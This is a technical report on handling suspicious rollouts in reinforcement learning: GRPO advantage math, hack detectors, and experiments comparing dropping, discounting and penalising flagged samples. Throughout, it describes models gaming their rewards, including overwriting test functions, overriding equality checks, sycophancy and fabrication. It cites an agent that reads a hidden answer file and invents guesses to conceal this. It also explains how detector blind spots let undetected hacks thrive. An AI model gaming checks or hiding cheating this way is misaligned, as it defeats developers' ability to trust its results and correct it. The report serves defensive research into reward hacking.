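# Down-weighting or discarding suspicious samples in reinforcement learning from feedback

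## What is a suspicious rollout, and what can a trainer do with it?

Reinforcement learning is a standard late stage in training large language models. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores are imperfect, so an attempt can sometimes score well without doing the task, and training then makes that kind of attempt more likely too. Developers can run a detector alongside the scorer to look for signs of cheating. But the result is often uncertain, and the developer has to decide what the optimizer should do with, for example, an attempt that the detector rates as 40 percent likely to be a cheat.

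### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from that distribution. At each training step, the trainer samples several rollouts per prompt and gives each a reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a checker (called a *verifier* in many papers), a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. For tasks without such a check, a reward model trained on human judgments provides the reward.

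How much a reward of 1 means depends on the prompt, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout gets it. The trainer therefore subtracts a baseline, and the difference is the *advantage*. A rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely, one with a negative advantage less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the rollouts themselves. For G rollouts on one prompt with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

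Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The optimizer then moves the parameters roughly along the sum of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the policy assigns to rollout yᵢ on prompt x. Practical versions clip the size of the step, and many add a term that keeps the policy near a reference model. Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so GRPO cannot directly reward the correct half of a program and penalize the other half. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that trainers tend to sample many rollouts per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others for that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per prompt.

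A common variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25. Dr. GRPO then gives each pass +0.75 and each failure −0.25, while GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, 0.433, and gives +1.73 and −0.58. GRPO gives a pass +2.65 if it is the only one, and +1 if four rollouts pass. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, criticized dividing by the standard deviation because it puts extra weight on questions that nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all solve. The paper also removed GRPO's division by response length, which made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones.

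With a group baseline, changing the reward of one rollout changes the advantages of all the others on the same prompt. If every rollout on a prompt gets the same reward, that prompt contributes no gradient. Some trainers already discard such groups for efficiency, so removing rollouts from an update is a familiar operation even when cheating is not a concern.

### Reward hacks

A *reward hack* is a rollout that earns reward without doing what the task intended. *Steering RL Training*, a set of experiments on the small open model Qwen3-4B, provides an unusually clear example. The model had to solve LeetCode programming problems, and the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The experimenters deliberately left in a flaw that let the model replace this function by defining its own with the same name. Some rollouts defined a function that returned immediately.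 Others defined one that printed the test values without comparing them with anything, or that checked only the easy examples from the problem statement.

Before training, 0.09 percent of the model's responses hacked the tests or attempted to. The model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and after 200 steps it exploited it on 79 percent of evaluation attempts. This is unsurprising given the advantage formula. If the group of eight above contained one honest pass and one hack, both would have reward 1 and advantage +0.75. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) state more generally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training objective is the total probability of acceptance, regardless of how that total divides between correct responses and what they call accepted errors.

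A model can hack programming tasks in many other ways. The environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* let a model override the equality operator so that every comparison returns true, exit with a success code before the tests run, or patch the test report to read "passed". Tasks outside programming can be hacked too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a medical chat task that a model can hack by sycophancy and a biography task that it can hack by making things up. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the developers of recent frontier models report reward hacking in their own model cards.

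### What detectors measure

Moya and colleagues prove that hacks cannot, in general, be found by studying the training record alone. If the record contains only prompts, rollouts, the checker's verdicts and quantities computed from them, it has the same distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. A detector therefore needs a source of information about correctness or cheating that the checker lacks.

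The simplest source is a hand-written rule, such as a search for a forbidden function name or for words in the model's reasoning that suggest a hack. A *probe* is a small classifier, trained on labeled examples, that reads the model's internal activations. *Steering RL Training* fitted one to activations from known hacks and known honest solutions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared three directions in activation space and found that a "shortcut" direction tracked hacking most closely. A *judge* is a language model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict, using its general knowledge and a prompt that describes the offense. Papers often call all three "monitors".

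The *suspicion score* s is the detector's output on a scale from 0 to 1. It is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequencies, so that among rollouts with a score of 0.3 about 30 percent are hacks. To turn scores into flags the trainer picks a threshold, and three ratios then describe the detector:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of honest rollouts that it flags.
- *Recall* is the share of hacks that it flags.
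- *Precision* is the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks.

(A trap for anyone reading this literature: when the subject is a checker, a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. When the subject is a detector, it is an honest rollout under suspicion.)

False positive rates vary widely between judge models. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) had six inexpensive judge models estimate the probability of reward hacking in about 5,000 transcripts. At a threshold of 0.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2 percent of the honest transcripts and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3 percent.

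Precision depends on how common hacks are, which changes greatly during training. At the untrained Qwen3-4B's hack rate of 0.09 percent, 10,000 rollouts contain 9 hacks. A detector with a hypothetical recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 3.5 percent, the rate Qwen 3.5 Flash had in the same comparison, would flag 8 of those hacks along with some 350 honest rollouts, giving it a precision of about 2 percent. At a hack rate of 79 percent, the same detector would have a precision of 99 percent. Calibration shifts for the same reason. Quan and colleagues aimed for similar numbers of hacks and clean examples in each category of their benchmark, and a judge calibrated on such a mixture would overstate suspicion early in a run, when hacks are rare.

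A detector can also rank rollouts well but assign them poorly calibrated probabilities. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest rollout. When Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge and tested it on sources absent from its training, average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but negative log-likelihood, which grows steeply with confident mistakes, rose from 0.550 to 1.373. Calibration matters less to a trainer who only applies a threshold, since that depends mostly on ranking, but when a trainer multiplies something by 1 − s, miscalibration directly affects the update.

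The *gray zone* is the range of scores in which the detector cannot reliably tell hacks from honest rollouts. Its width depends on the detector. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored most honest transcripts near 0 and most hacks near 100, whereas GPT-5 Nano's scores were spread across the whole scale. The width probably depends on the task too, since the four strongest judges with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of multi-turn tool-use transcripts than on the other sources. Those collections differ from the rest in several ways, so length or tool use may not be the cause. Some detectors' scores don't show which rollouts are borderline. For example, the judge in *Steering RL Training*, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to answer 1 or 0, so borderline rollouts got the same scores as clear ones.

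A detector can also have a blind spot. In a toy task from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model earns extra reward for padding its answers with intensifiers. The detector catches "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but never "indeed", which it passes with no sign of uncertainty. This is an *exploitable error*, one that depends on a feature the policy can learn to produce. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) contrasts such errors with random ones, which occur regardless of what the response contains, so the policy can't seek them out.

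### The treatments

Write r for a rollout's reward, b for the group baseline and s for the suspicion score. The trainer's main options are these:

| Treatment | What the trainer does | Reward | Weight in the update | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Uses the advantage r − b as it stands | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gradient weighting | Uses w(r − b), with w between 0 and 1, for example w = 1 − s | Unchanged | Reduced | Unchanged |
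| Reward discounting | Replaces r with (1 − s)r, then computes b | Reduced in proportion to s | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Dropping | Leaves the rollout out of the update | Unused | Zero | Unchanged |
| Penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount from r if the detector flags the rollout, then computes b | Reduced by a fixed amount | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Audit | Pays for a trusted check, then acts on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Increased |

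The word "down-weighting" can refer to the operation in either the second row or the third. Gradient weighting shrinks the advantage but keeps its sign, so a suspicious success still becomes more likely, only by less. Reward discounting happens before the trainer computes the baseline, so it can push a suspicious success below the group average, and the update then makes that success less likely. SignCert-PO, the method of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is an example of gradient weighting. It multiplies each advantage by a reliability weight so that responses whose reward is in doubt contribute less.

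A penalty is a third treatment, and it takes as much reward from a rollout just over the suspicion threshold as from a blatant hack. *Steering RL Training* set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, so a flagged success scored like a failure. The experiments compared this penalty with dropping flagged rollouts, which the paper calls screening. Work on reward hacking often compares changing a rollout's reward with removing the rollout, but these comparisons do not test partial weights of either sort.

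Dropping a rollout resembles gradient weighting with w = 0, except that the trainer must also decide whether the dropped rollout still counts toward the group average, which papers do not always specify. If it does, a dropped hack with reward 1 still raises the baseline and lowers the advantage of every other rollout for that prompt.

Unlike the other options, an audit does not itself change the reward or the weight. Moya and colleagues define it as a check of whether one particular accepted response is correct, which rules out every account of correctness that disagrees with the result. The trainer still has to choose what to do next, but no longer has the same doubt about the response. Ward and colleagues propose another option, which is not in the table. They leave the reward unchanged and confine the update from a flagged rollout to extra parameters, which they delete after training.

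### Two reasons for suspicion

A rollout can be suspicious because the reward may be wrong or because the behavior may be unacceptable. Both are true of a plain reward hack, so the two reasons are easy to confuse.

Suspicious behavior and incorrect rewards don't always occur together. In *Steering RL Training*, 14 percent of responses at the end of training without any intervention solved the problem correctly and also overwrote the test function. The reward for those responses was right, since the code passed the real tests, but few developers would want a model that habitually tampers with its own evaluation. The reward can also be wrong when the model has done nothing suspicious, as when an honest but incorrect program passes because the tests aren't thorough enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3 percent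 of sampled programs that a larger test set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were actually wrong, so the larger set had errors too.

Better tests or an audit can settle doubt about the reward, which is a question of fact. In the meantime, the trainer can treat the reward as a noisy number and try to estimate the true one. That estimate can't settle doubt about the behavior, which depends on what the developer is willing to permit. Gupta and Joshi similarly observe that the intended reward for a checker is already a choice, because a developer who cares about valid reasoning will count a right answer from flawed steps as an error.

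The choice affects how accurate a detector appears. On held-out examples, the judge in *Steering RL Training* was 67 percent accurate at identifying successful hacks and 84 percent accurate when attempted hacks also counted. A trainer who drops or penalizes everything the judge flags will thus do so to some correct solutions, and whether those are mistakes depends on which doubt the detector was meant to address. The experimenters trained their probe to flag only successful hacks.

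An audit that checks only whether the final answer is correct can miss cheating. In one example from the benchmark of Quan and colleagues, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file in its environment, then invents plausible guesses to hide this. Its final answer is correct, so the audit would pass it every time.

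## How does each treatment change what the model learns?

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for one prompt. Two are honest successes, two are successes that the detector flags as suspicious, and four are failures. The checker gives every success a reward of 1 and every failure 0, so the group mean is 0.5. The table gives the advantages under each treatment, mean-centered as in Dr. GRPO.

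| Treatment of the two suspicious successes | Each honest success | Each suspicious success | Each failure | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient weight 0.5, old baseline | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient weight 0.5, weighted baseline | +0.571 | +0.286 | −0.429 | 0 |
| Drop, old baseline | +0.5 | none | −0.5 | −1 |
| Drop, baseline recomputed over the other six | +0.667 | none | −0.333 | 0 |
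| Discount the reward to 0.5 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Penalty equal to the reward | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

A gradient weight of 0.5 halves each suspicious success's effective advantage, from +0.5 to +0.25. Discounting the reward to 0.5 lowers the group mean to 0.375, so the suspicious successes have an advantage of +0.125. If the trainer discounts their reward below 1/3, it falls below the group mean and the model learns to avoid them. A penalty equal to the reward gives them the same total reward as the failures.

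A positive gradient weight changes how fast the model learns from a suspicious success, but not the direction of the update. Dropping the sample makes the model neither more nor less likely to repeat the behavior, while discounting its reward or adding a penalty can make the model less likely to repeat it.

Penalizing a suspicious sample also changes what the model learns from the rest of its group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) states that adding Δ to one reward in a group of G moves the mean by Δ/G, and the advantages still sum to zero. In the example, the penalty raises the advantage of the honest successes from +0.5 to +0.75 and halves the negative advantage of the failures. A penalty above 2 would bring the group mean below zero, and the trainer would reinforce the failures.

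Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which limits how negative a penalized rollout's advantage can become. The same paper proves that in a group of G rollouts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 2.65 when G is 8. As the penalty on one of eight rollouts grows, its advantage approaches −2.65 and the advantages of the other seven approach +0.38, whether or not they solved the problem. A very large penalty therefore leaves almost no difference in advantage between honest successes and failures on that prompt.

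### Recomputing the baseline

In two rows of the table, the advantages don't sum to zero because the trainer removed or down-weighted the suspicious successes but kept a baseline that includes their full rewards. Keeping that baseline partly undoes the treatment.

The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each possible response. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use such a policy for a simulation. One update changes the logit of response c in proportion to

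Σ Aᵢ (1[yᵢ = c] − π(c)) = (total advantage of the rollouts equal to c) − π(c) Σ Aᵢ

where 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 if rollout i is response c and 0 otherwise. If the advantages sum to zero, the last term vanishes. If they sum to a negative number, every response gets a boost in proportion to its current probability, including responses the trainer dropped.

If the two suspicious successes are samples of one response with probability 0.25, keeping them pushes that response's logit up by 1, or 0.5 for each rollout. Dropping them but keeping the old baseline still pushes the logit up by 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, because the remaining advantages sum to −1, so a quarter of the reinforcement remains. The formula above implies that, when the dropped rollouts all earned full reward, the fraction of reinforcement that remains equals the share of rollouts the trainer dropped. The mistake of keeping the old baseline therefore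 matters little when hacks are rare. But if a policy hacks on 79 percent of its rollouts and the trainer drops them all, 79 percent of the push toward hacking remains.

Recomputing the baseline fixes this. In their routing method, Ward and colleagues leave flagged rollouts out of the group mean, so the advantages that update the retained parameters sum to zero. They still compute the standard deviation over the whole group, and if the monitor flags every rollout, they use the mean of them all. For gradient weighting, the equivalent fix is to use a weighted mean, Σwr/Σw, which is 3/7 in the example. With the unweighted mean, a suspicious response given a weight of 0.5 gets 0.625 times the push it would get at full weight.

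*RAGEN-2* (2026) formally defines filtering as a mask on the gradient. It notes that dividing the update by the number of rollouts kept, instead of the number generated, only rescales the gradient. This rescaling does not bring the sum back to zero. The paper also notes that filtering happens after sampling and leaves the distribution of rollouts unchanged, so a policy that hacks will keep producing hacks for the filter to remove.

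Even with the right baseline, dropping the suspicious successes can change how likely they are. Their logit stays where it was, but the update raises the logits of honest successes and lowers those of failures, and the probabilities must add up to 1. In the example, failures are twice as common as honest successes, so lowering them frees more probability than the honest successes absorb, and the dropped response gets some of the rest. Its log-probability rises at about 22 percent of the rate it would if kept. Once honest successes outnumber failures, the effect reverses and the dropped response becomes less likely.

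### When a discount becomes a punishment

The 1/3 in the example depends on the rest of the group. Let h be the number of honest successes, k the number of suspicious ones, and d the discounted reward of each suspicious one. Its advantage is

d − (h + kd)/G

which is negative when d < h/(G − k). The right-hand side is the success rate among the other rollouts. A discounted success therefore has to beat the honest alternative on the same prompt, and the same suspicion score can lead to opposite results on different prompts. With d = 1 − s and a suspicion score of 0.4, the reward is 0.6. On an easy prompt with five honest successes, two suspicious ones and one failure, the cutoff is 5/6, and the trainer punishes the suspicious rollouts. On a hard prompt with no honest successes, the cutoff is zero, and every discount short of a complete one still reinforces them.

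This makes some sense if the scores are calibrated and a hack deserves a reward of 0, because (1 − s)r is then the expected value of the reward the rollout should have had. A rollout that is only 60 percent likely to be honest is worse than average on a prompt where honest success is common, but it is the best one available when nothing else works. However, hard prompts are also where hacking can raise a policy's reward the most, so the discount does the least to discourage hacking on the prompts where a developer may most want to prevent it.

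Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a discount on suspicious rewards. If a prompt has two suspicious successes with reward 1 and six failures with reward 0, discounting the successes to 0.5 or 0.05 shrinks the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. The advantages therefore stay at +1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. A penalty equal to the full reward does change the update, because it makes all eight rewards equal and leaves no gradient.

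The sign of a discounted sample's advantage can also depend on which other rollouts are sampled. In the original example, a suspicious success worth 0.3 gets an advantage of −0.025, but it would have got +0.1 if one of the two honest successes had been a failure. *MC-GRPO* (2026) notes that because all rollouts for a prompt share one baseline, a small error in it can reverse the direction of several updates at once. The paper proposes the group median as a steadier baseline. With a mean baseline, such reversals can't happen when rewards are only 0 or 1, because no success can fall below the mean. Discounting makes them possible by introducing rewards between 0 and 1.

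Developers use discounts of this kind in practice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's model began asking unnecessary follow-up questions after training on tasks with a simulated user. The team added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One flagged padding, such as needless follow-up questions, and the other flagged responses that withheld content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. The team weighted each flag by its precision against human labels and multiplied the reward by the resulting factors, so a flag that was often wrong reduced the reward less. The unwanted questions became less frequent, but this is a fairly mild test because follow-up questions are easy to recognize and easy to leave out.

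### Noise and step size

Shrinking or removing rollouts leaves less data behind each update. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted rollouts that would give an equally precise average:

(Σw)² / Σw²

If the averaged quantities are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², so the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², replaces the usual n. In the example, six weights of 1 and two of 0.5 give 7²/6.5, or about 7.5. Dropping the two down-weighted rollouts gives 6. Lowering their weight to 0.1 instead gives 6.4, which loses most of the precision that dropping them would lose.

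A larger effective sample size is not always better. If 790 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, and a detector has 90 percent recall and a 3.5 percent false positive rate, dropping the flagged rollouts leaves about 282, of which 79 are hacks. Giving the flagged rollouts a weight of 0.5 instead raises the effective sample size to about 890, but most of the increase comes from hacks. The formula doesn't account for how useful each rollout is for training. It also ignores how rollouts are grouped by prompt, so six failures on one prompt have an effective sample size of 6 but provide no gradient.

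Halving every weight also leaves the effective sample size unchanged, and it has little effect on how fast the model learns, because most trainers use the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If all gradients halve, the numerator and the denominator both halve, so the step stays the same size. Ward and colleagues had to work around this because their method deliberately changes the overall gradient scale in each set of extra parameters. Adam would have canceled that change, so they estimated the gradient magnitude from the unscaled gradients.

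Under Adam, then, the weight of suspicious rollouts matters only relative to the weight of the others. This can make gradient weighting almost useless late in a run. In the earlier group of two suspicious successes and six failures, giving the successes a weight of 0.1 with a weighted baseline shrinks their advantages from +0.75 to +0.097 and those of the failures from −0.25 to −0.032. All the advantages fall to about 13 percent of their former size, so the direction of the update doesn't change. If only a few groups look like this, groups with honest successes dominate the update. But if the policy already relies on a hack for nearly all its successes, Adam scales the small gradients up again and training continues in the same direction at close to full speed.

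The cancellation is only partial, for two reasons. First, Adam takes time to adjust. With β2 at its common value of 0.999, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps, so a sudden drop in gradient size slows learning for a good part of a typical run. Second, many trainers add a term that keeps the policy near a reference model, and a weight on the advantages doesn't shrink that term.

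Work on noisy rewards shows why the second reason matters. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2026) assumes a checker that accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, where these probabilities depend only on whether the answer is right. In expectation, this multiplies the difference in reward between right and wrong answers by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With rates of 15 and 5 percent, the factor is 0.8, and right answers still get the higher advantage. Even so, the paper proves that training with a reference term settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with clean rewards. By the same logic, down-weighting the gradient from hacks weakens the reward's pull toward them but not the reference model's pull back, so it should both slow the growth of hacking and lower the rate at which it settles. Without a reference term, it should only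 slow the growth.

### How the hacked share grows

A group of eight shows what one update does to the logits of a simple policy. In a neural network all responses share parameters, so reinforcing one of them changes the probability of others that never appeared in the batch. Moya and colleagues analyze this case by dividing all responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. For each class, let u be the gradient of the log-probability of that class, that is, the direction in parameter space that makes the class more likely. If the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward, the log-odds z = log(q/(1 − q)) change at the rate

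dz/dt = p(1 − p) [ (u_H − u_G)·(u_G − u_N) + q‖u_H − u_G‖² ]

The part with q is called *hack bias* in the paper. It is never negative, and it arises because hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a policy that hacks more also trains on more hacks.

The other part is *leakage* from correct responses to hacks. It is positive if hacks lie further than correct responses along the direction from rejected responses to correct ones. Suppose correct programs define helper functions more often than failing ones do, and hacks define them more often still. Training only on correct programs would then teach the model to define helper functions, which would raise the probability of hacks most. Leakage can also be negative. In a policy with three responses and a separate logit for each, the dot product is −1 and the squared distance is 2. The bracket then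 equals 2q − 1, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already outnumber correct responses.

Correct responses can become more common even as the hacked share, q, grows, if total acceptance, p, rises quickly enough. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls exactly when p·dq/dt exceeds (1 − q)·dp/dt. In their simulations with a simple policy, the outcome depended on the initial hacked share. Correctness improved when that share was 0.1, improved and then declined when it was 0.3, and declined from the start when it was 0.5.

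They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits by given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest, so copying it was a hack. Correct responses and hacks were equally common in the demonstrations used to prepare the model. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The task is artificial and the hack was available on every prompt, but the result shows that the tendency persists with sampled gradients and an ordinary optimizer, neither of which the theory includes. The theory also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response, and it gives the rate of change only at the current policy, so it doesn't guarantee that a growing share will keep growing.

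### The treatments in the same equation

The equation describes training with the hacks left in. The following derivation extends it to dropping. Suppose the detector flags every hack and nothing else, and the trainer recomputes the baseline over the remaining rollouts. Write P(G), P(H) and P(N) for the probabilities of the three classes. The new baseline is b = P(G)/(P(G) + P(N)), and the expected update is

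P(G)(1 − b)u_G − P(N)b·u_N = [P(G)P(N)/(P(G) + P(N))] (u_G − u_N)

For any update, the rate of change of z is the dot product of the update with u_H − u_G. This gives

dz/dt = [P(G)P(N)/(P(G) + P(N))] (u_H − u_G)·(u_G − u_N)

Dropping hacks removes hack bias but leaves leakage, with a somewhat smaller factor in front (1/6 instead of 1/4 at the proportions of the eight-rollout example). Hacks therefore no longer reinforce further hacking. But dropping them doesn't counteract leakage, so if leakage is positive, the hacked share grows even though the model never trains on a hack. When a dropped behavior spreads anyway in an experiment, the detector may still have been perfect, though an imperfect one is often the simpler explanation.

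The same algebra covers the remaining treatments, as long as the advantages sum to zero. Each replaces q in the hack-bias term with another number, which equals the total advantage of the hacks divided by the total taken from the failures. In the eight-rollout example, with the suspicious successes as the hacks, the numbers are:

- 1/2 if the trainer keeps them
- 1/3 with a gradient weight of 0.5
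- 1/6 with the reward discounted to 0.5
- 0 if the trainer drops them
- −1/2 with a penalty equal to the reward

Only a negative number works against positive leakage, and a gradient weight can't produce one. Whether −1/2 is enough depends on the size of the leakage, which a developer will rarely know.

Gradient weighting can sometimes prevent a hack from taking over, not just delay it. In the three-response policy, hacks with weight w gain on correct responses only if w·P(H) > P(G). With w = 0.5, hacks must be more than twice as common as correct responses to gain on them. A policy that starts below that ratio will move toward correct responses, whereas with full weight it might have moved toward hacks. This works only if the policy already finds correct responses fairly often. Otherwise, P(G) is close to zero, and the hack eventually takes over at any positive weight.

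Real detectors miss some hacks. If the misses are random, dropping and penalizing have quite different effects. With recall R, dropping removes a fraction R of the hacks and leaves the rest at full weight, so the average hack has a gradient weight of 1 − R, which is still positive. A penalty equal to the reward gives the average hack a reward of 1 − R, so it acts like a discount. At 90 percent recall, dropping leaves hacking with a tenth of its weight and still pushes the model toward it. The penalty leaves an average reward of 0.1, well below the cutoff of 1/3 in the example, so the average push is away from hacking. However, the penalty also leaves a net push toward the hack on prompts where fewer than a tenth of the other rollouts succeed.

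This holds only while the detector's misses are random. If the detector has an exploitable error, hacks that use it keep their full weight and full reward under both treatments. Penalizing detectable hacks then makes undetectable ones relatively more rewarding.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Leakage concerns hacks, but any property of a model's responses can spread in the same way. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection. Give each response a number τ for how strongly it shows some trait, and let T be the policy's average. Let ω be the ratio of the response's probability after an update to its probability before. Then

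ΔT = Cov(ω, τ) + E[ω Δτ]

The covariance is the *selection* term. A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it become more probable. The other term, *transmission*, measures changes in the trait value of a given response. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, because a sycophantic answer is sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it.

A trait can spread because the reward favors it, because it tends to accompany something the reward favors, or because updates to other responses raise it through shared parameters. Soubki and colleagues call it *trait hitchhiking* when training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not target. In their simulation with separate logits, they gave responses a trait that had no effect on reward and varied only its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer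 when it was negative.

The main test used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts included a hint such as "Another person suggested D," which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the training condition. A control condition had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, the experimenters gave the trained model 512 questions with two different wrong hints each and recorded whether its answer followed the hint.

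In the 10 percent, 25 percent and no-hint conditions, wrong hints had almost no influence by the end of training. The model followed nearly every wrong hint in one of three runs at 50 percent, and in two of three at both 75 and 90 percent. It could have learned the arithmetic, since the control model answered 99 percent of the questions correctly without a hint. But with four options, a hint that is right half the time is much better than guessing, and copying it was evidently easier to learn than multiplication. Three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that identical conditions can lead to opposite results.

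Across conditions, the final change calculated from the covariance differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 on average over the runs. The equation is an identity, so this close match was expected and confirms only that the sampling method works. The equation also can't forecast the change, because computing ω requires the probabilities after the update. The paper therefore presents it as a form of accounting.

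A hack detector would probably do little to prevent hint-following. When the hint is right, a response that copies it has the correct answer and deserves its reward, at least if the developer wants only correctness. Dropping the clear hacks would leave such responses in the update. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the trait value from the reward. In this report's terms, that is a penalty, and it has the same effects on the baseline and the rest of the group as other penalties.

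The accounting could be useful for dropped rollouts, however. A trainer who drops a rollout can still compute its probability before and after the update, though this requires an extra pass through the model. If the average log-probability of dropped rollouts keeps rising, the behavior is spreading despite the filter, and the trainer learns this without waiting for a later evaluation. The check covers only hacks that the detector caught. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, proposes a separate framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training.

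Natural selection is an imperfect analogy for penalizing flagged hacks. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) observes that mutation does not preferentially produce the variants that selection rewards, whereas gradient training moves behavior toward higher expected reward. Penalizing flagged hacks changes the reward that the gradient follows, and the paper argues that this can create behavior the monitor misses as well as favor such behavior where it already exists. Dropping flagged samples changes that reward much less directly, but it still gives undetected hacks an advantage over detected ones.

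## What happened when flagged rollouts were dropped, penalised or discounted?

Few experiments have compared two treatments using the same detector. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda made the most direct comparison of dropping with a penalty in *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) and a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). Tests of milder treatments are rarer, and the one with the most striking result used a discount so large that it worked as a penalty.

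### Dropping and penalties with a perfect detector

In the 2025 experiments, the experimenters trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps of GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts per step. A solution that passed the tests earned a reward of 3.0, and a correctly formatted answer earned another 0.5. A flagged rollout either had 3.0 deducted from its reward or was dropped from the update. They tested both treatments with five detectors: one that used the true labels, two that randomly flipped some true labels to reach 90 and 70 percent accuracy, a probe, and a judge model. They ran each combination three times, then measured hacking on 113 test problems with the loophole open, and coding ability with it closed.

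With the perfect detector, the trained models hacked on about 0 percent of attempts when flagged rollouts were penalised and 0.9 percent when they were dropped, compared with 79 percent with neither treatment. Both groups also solved more problems than models trained in an environment without the loophole, which surprised the experimenters. In some of the runs that dropped flagged rollouts, hacking still rose slowly, although no hacks were used to update the model.

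The previous section's leakage term allows for this, and in this experiment the leak probably came from how a hack was defined. The detector flagged a rollout only if it overwrote the test function and its code failed the real tests. Correct solutions that also overwrote the function stayed in the update at full reward. Dropping flagged rollouts therefore removed overwriting only where the code was wrong, which made overwriting look like a sign of success.

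A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time whether or not it overwrites the tests, and 8 of 16 rollouts overwrite them. Those 8 include 2 correct solutions and 6 hacks, and the other 8 include 2 correct solutions and 6 failures. With a reward of 1 for each accepted rollout and a mean baseline over the rollouts that remain, the total advantages are:

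| Treatment | All rollouts that overwrite | All rollouts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Drop the hacks | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Penalize the hacks by the full reward | 0 | 0 |
| Drop every rollout that overwrites | none | 0 |

Dropping only the hacks, meaning rollouts that overwrite the tests and get the answer wrong, leaves 40 percent of the training pressure toward overwriting. Penalising them removes that pressure because they stay in the group and count as failures. The training records fit this account. Attempts to overwrite the tests persisted and grew in runs that dropped hacks, while runs that penalised them had few or no upticks in hacking. A developer who wants to drop rollouts can avoid the problem by having the detector flag all overwriting, whether or not the answer is right, but this also discards some correct solutions.

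### A clean dataset that taught hacking

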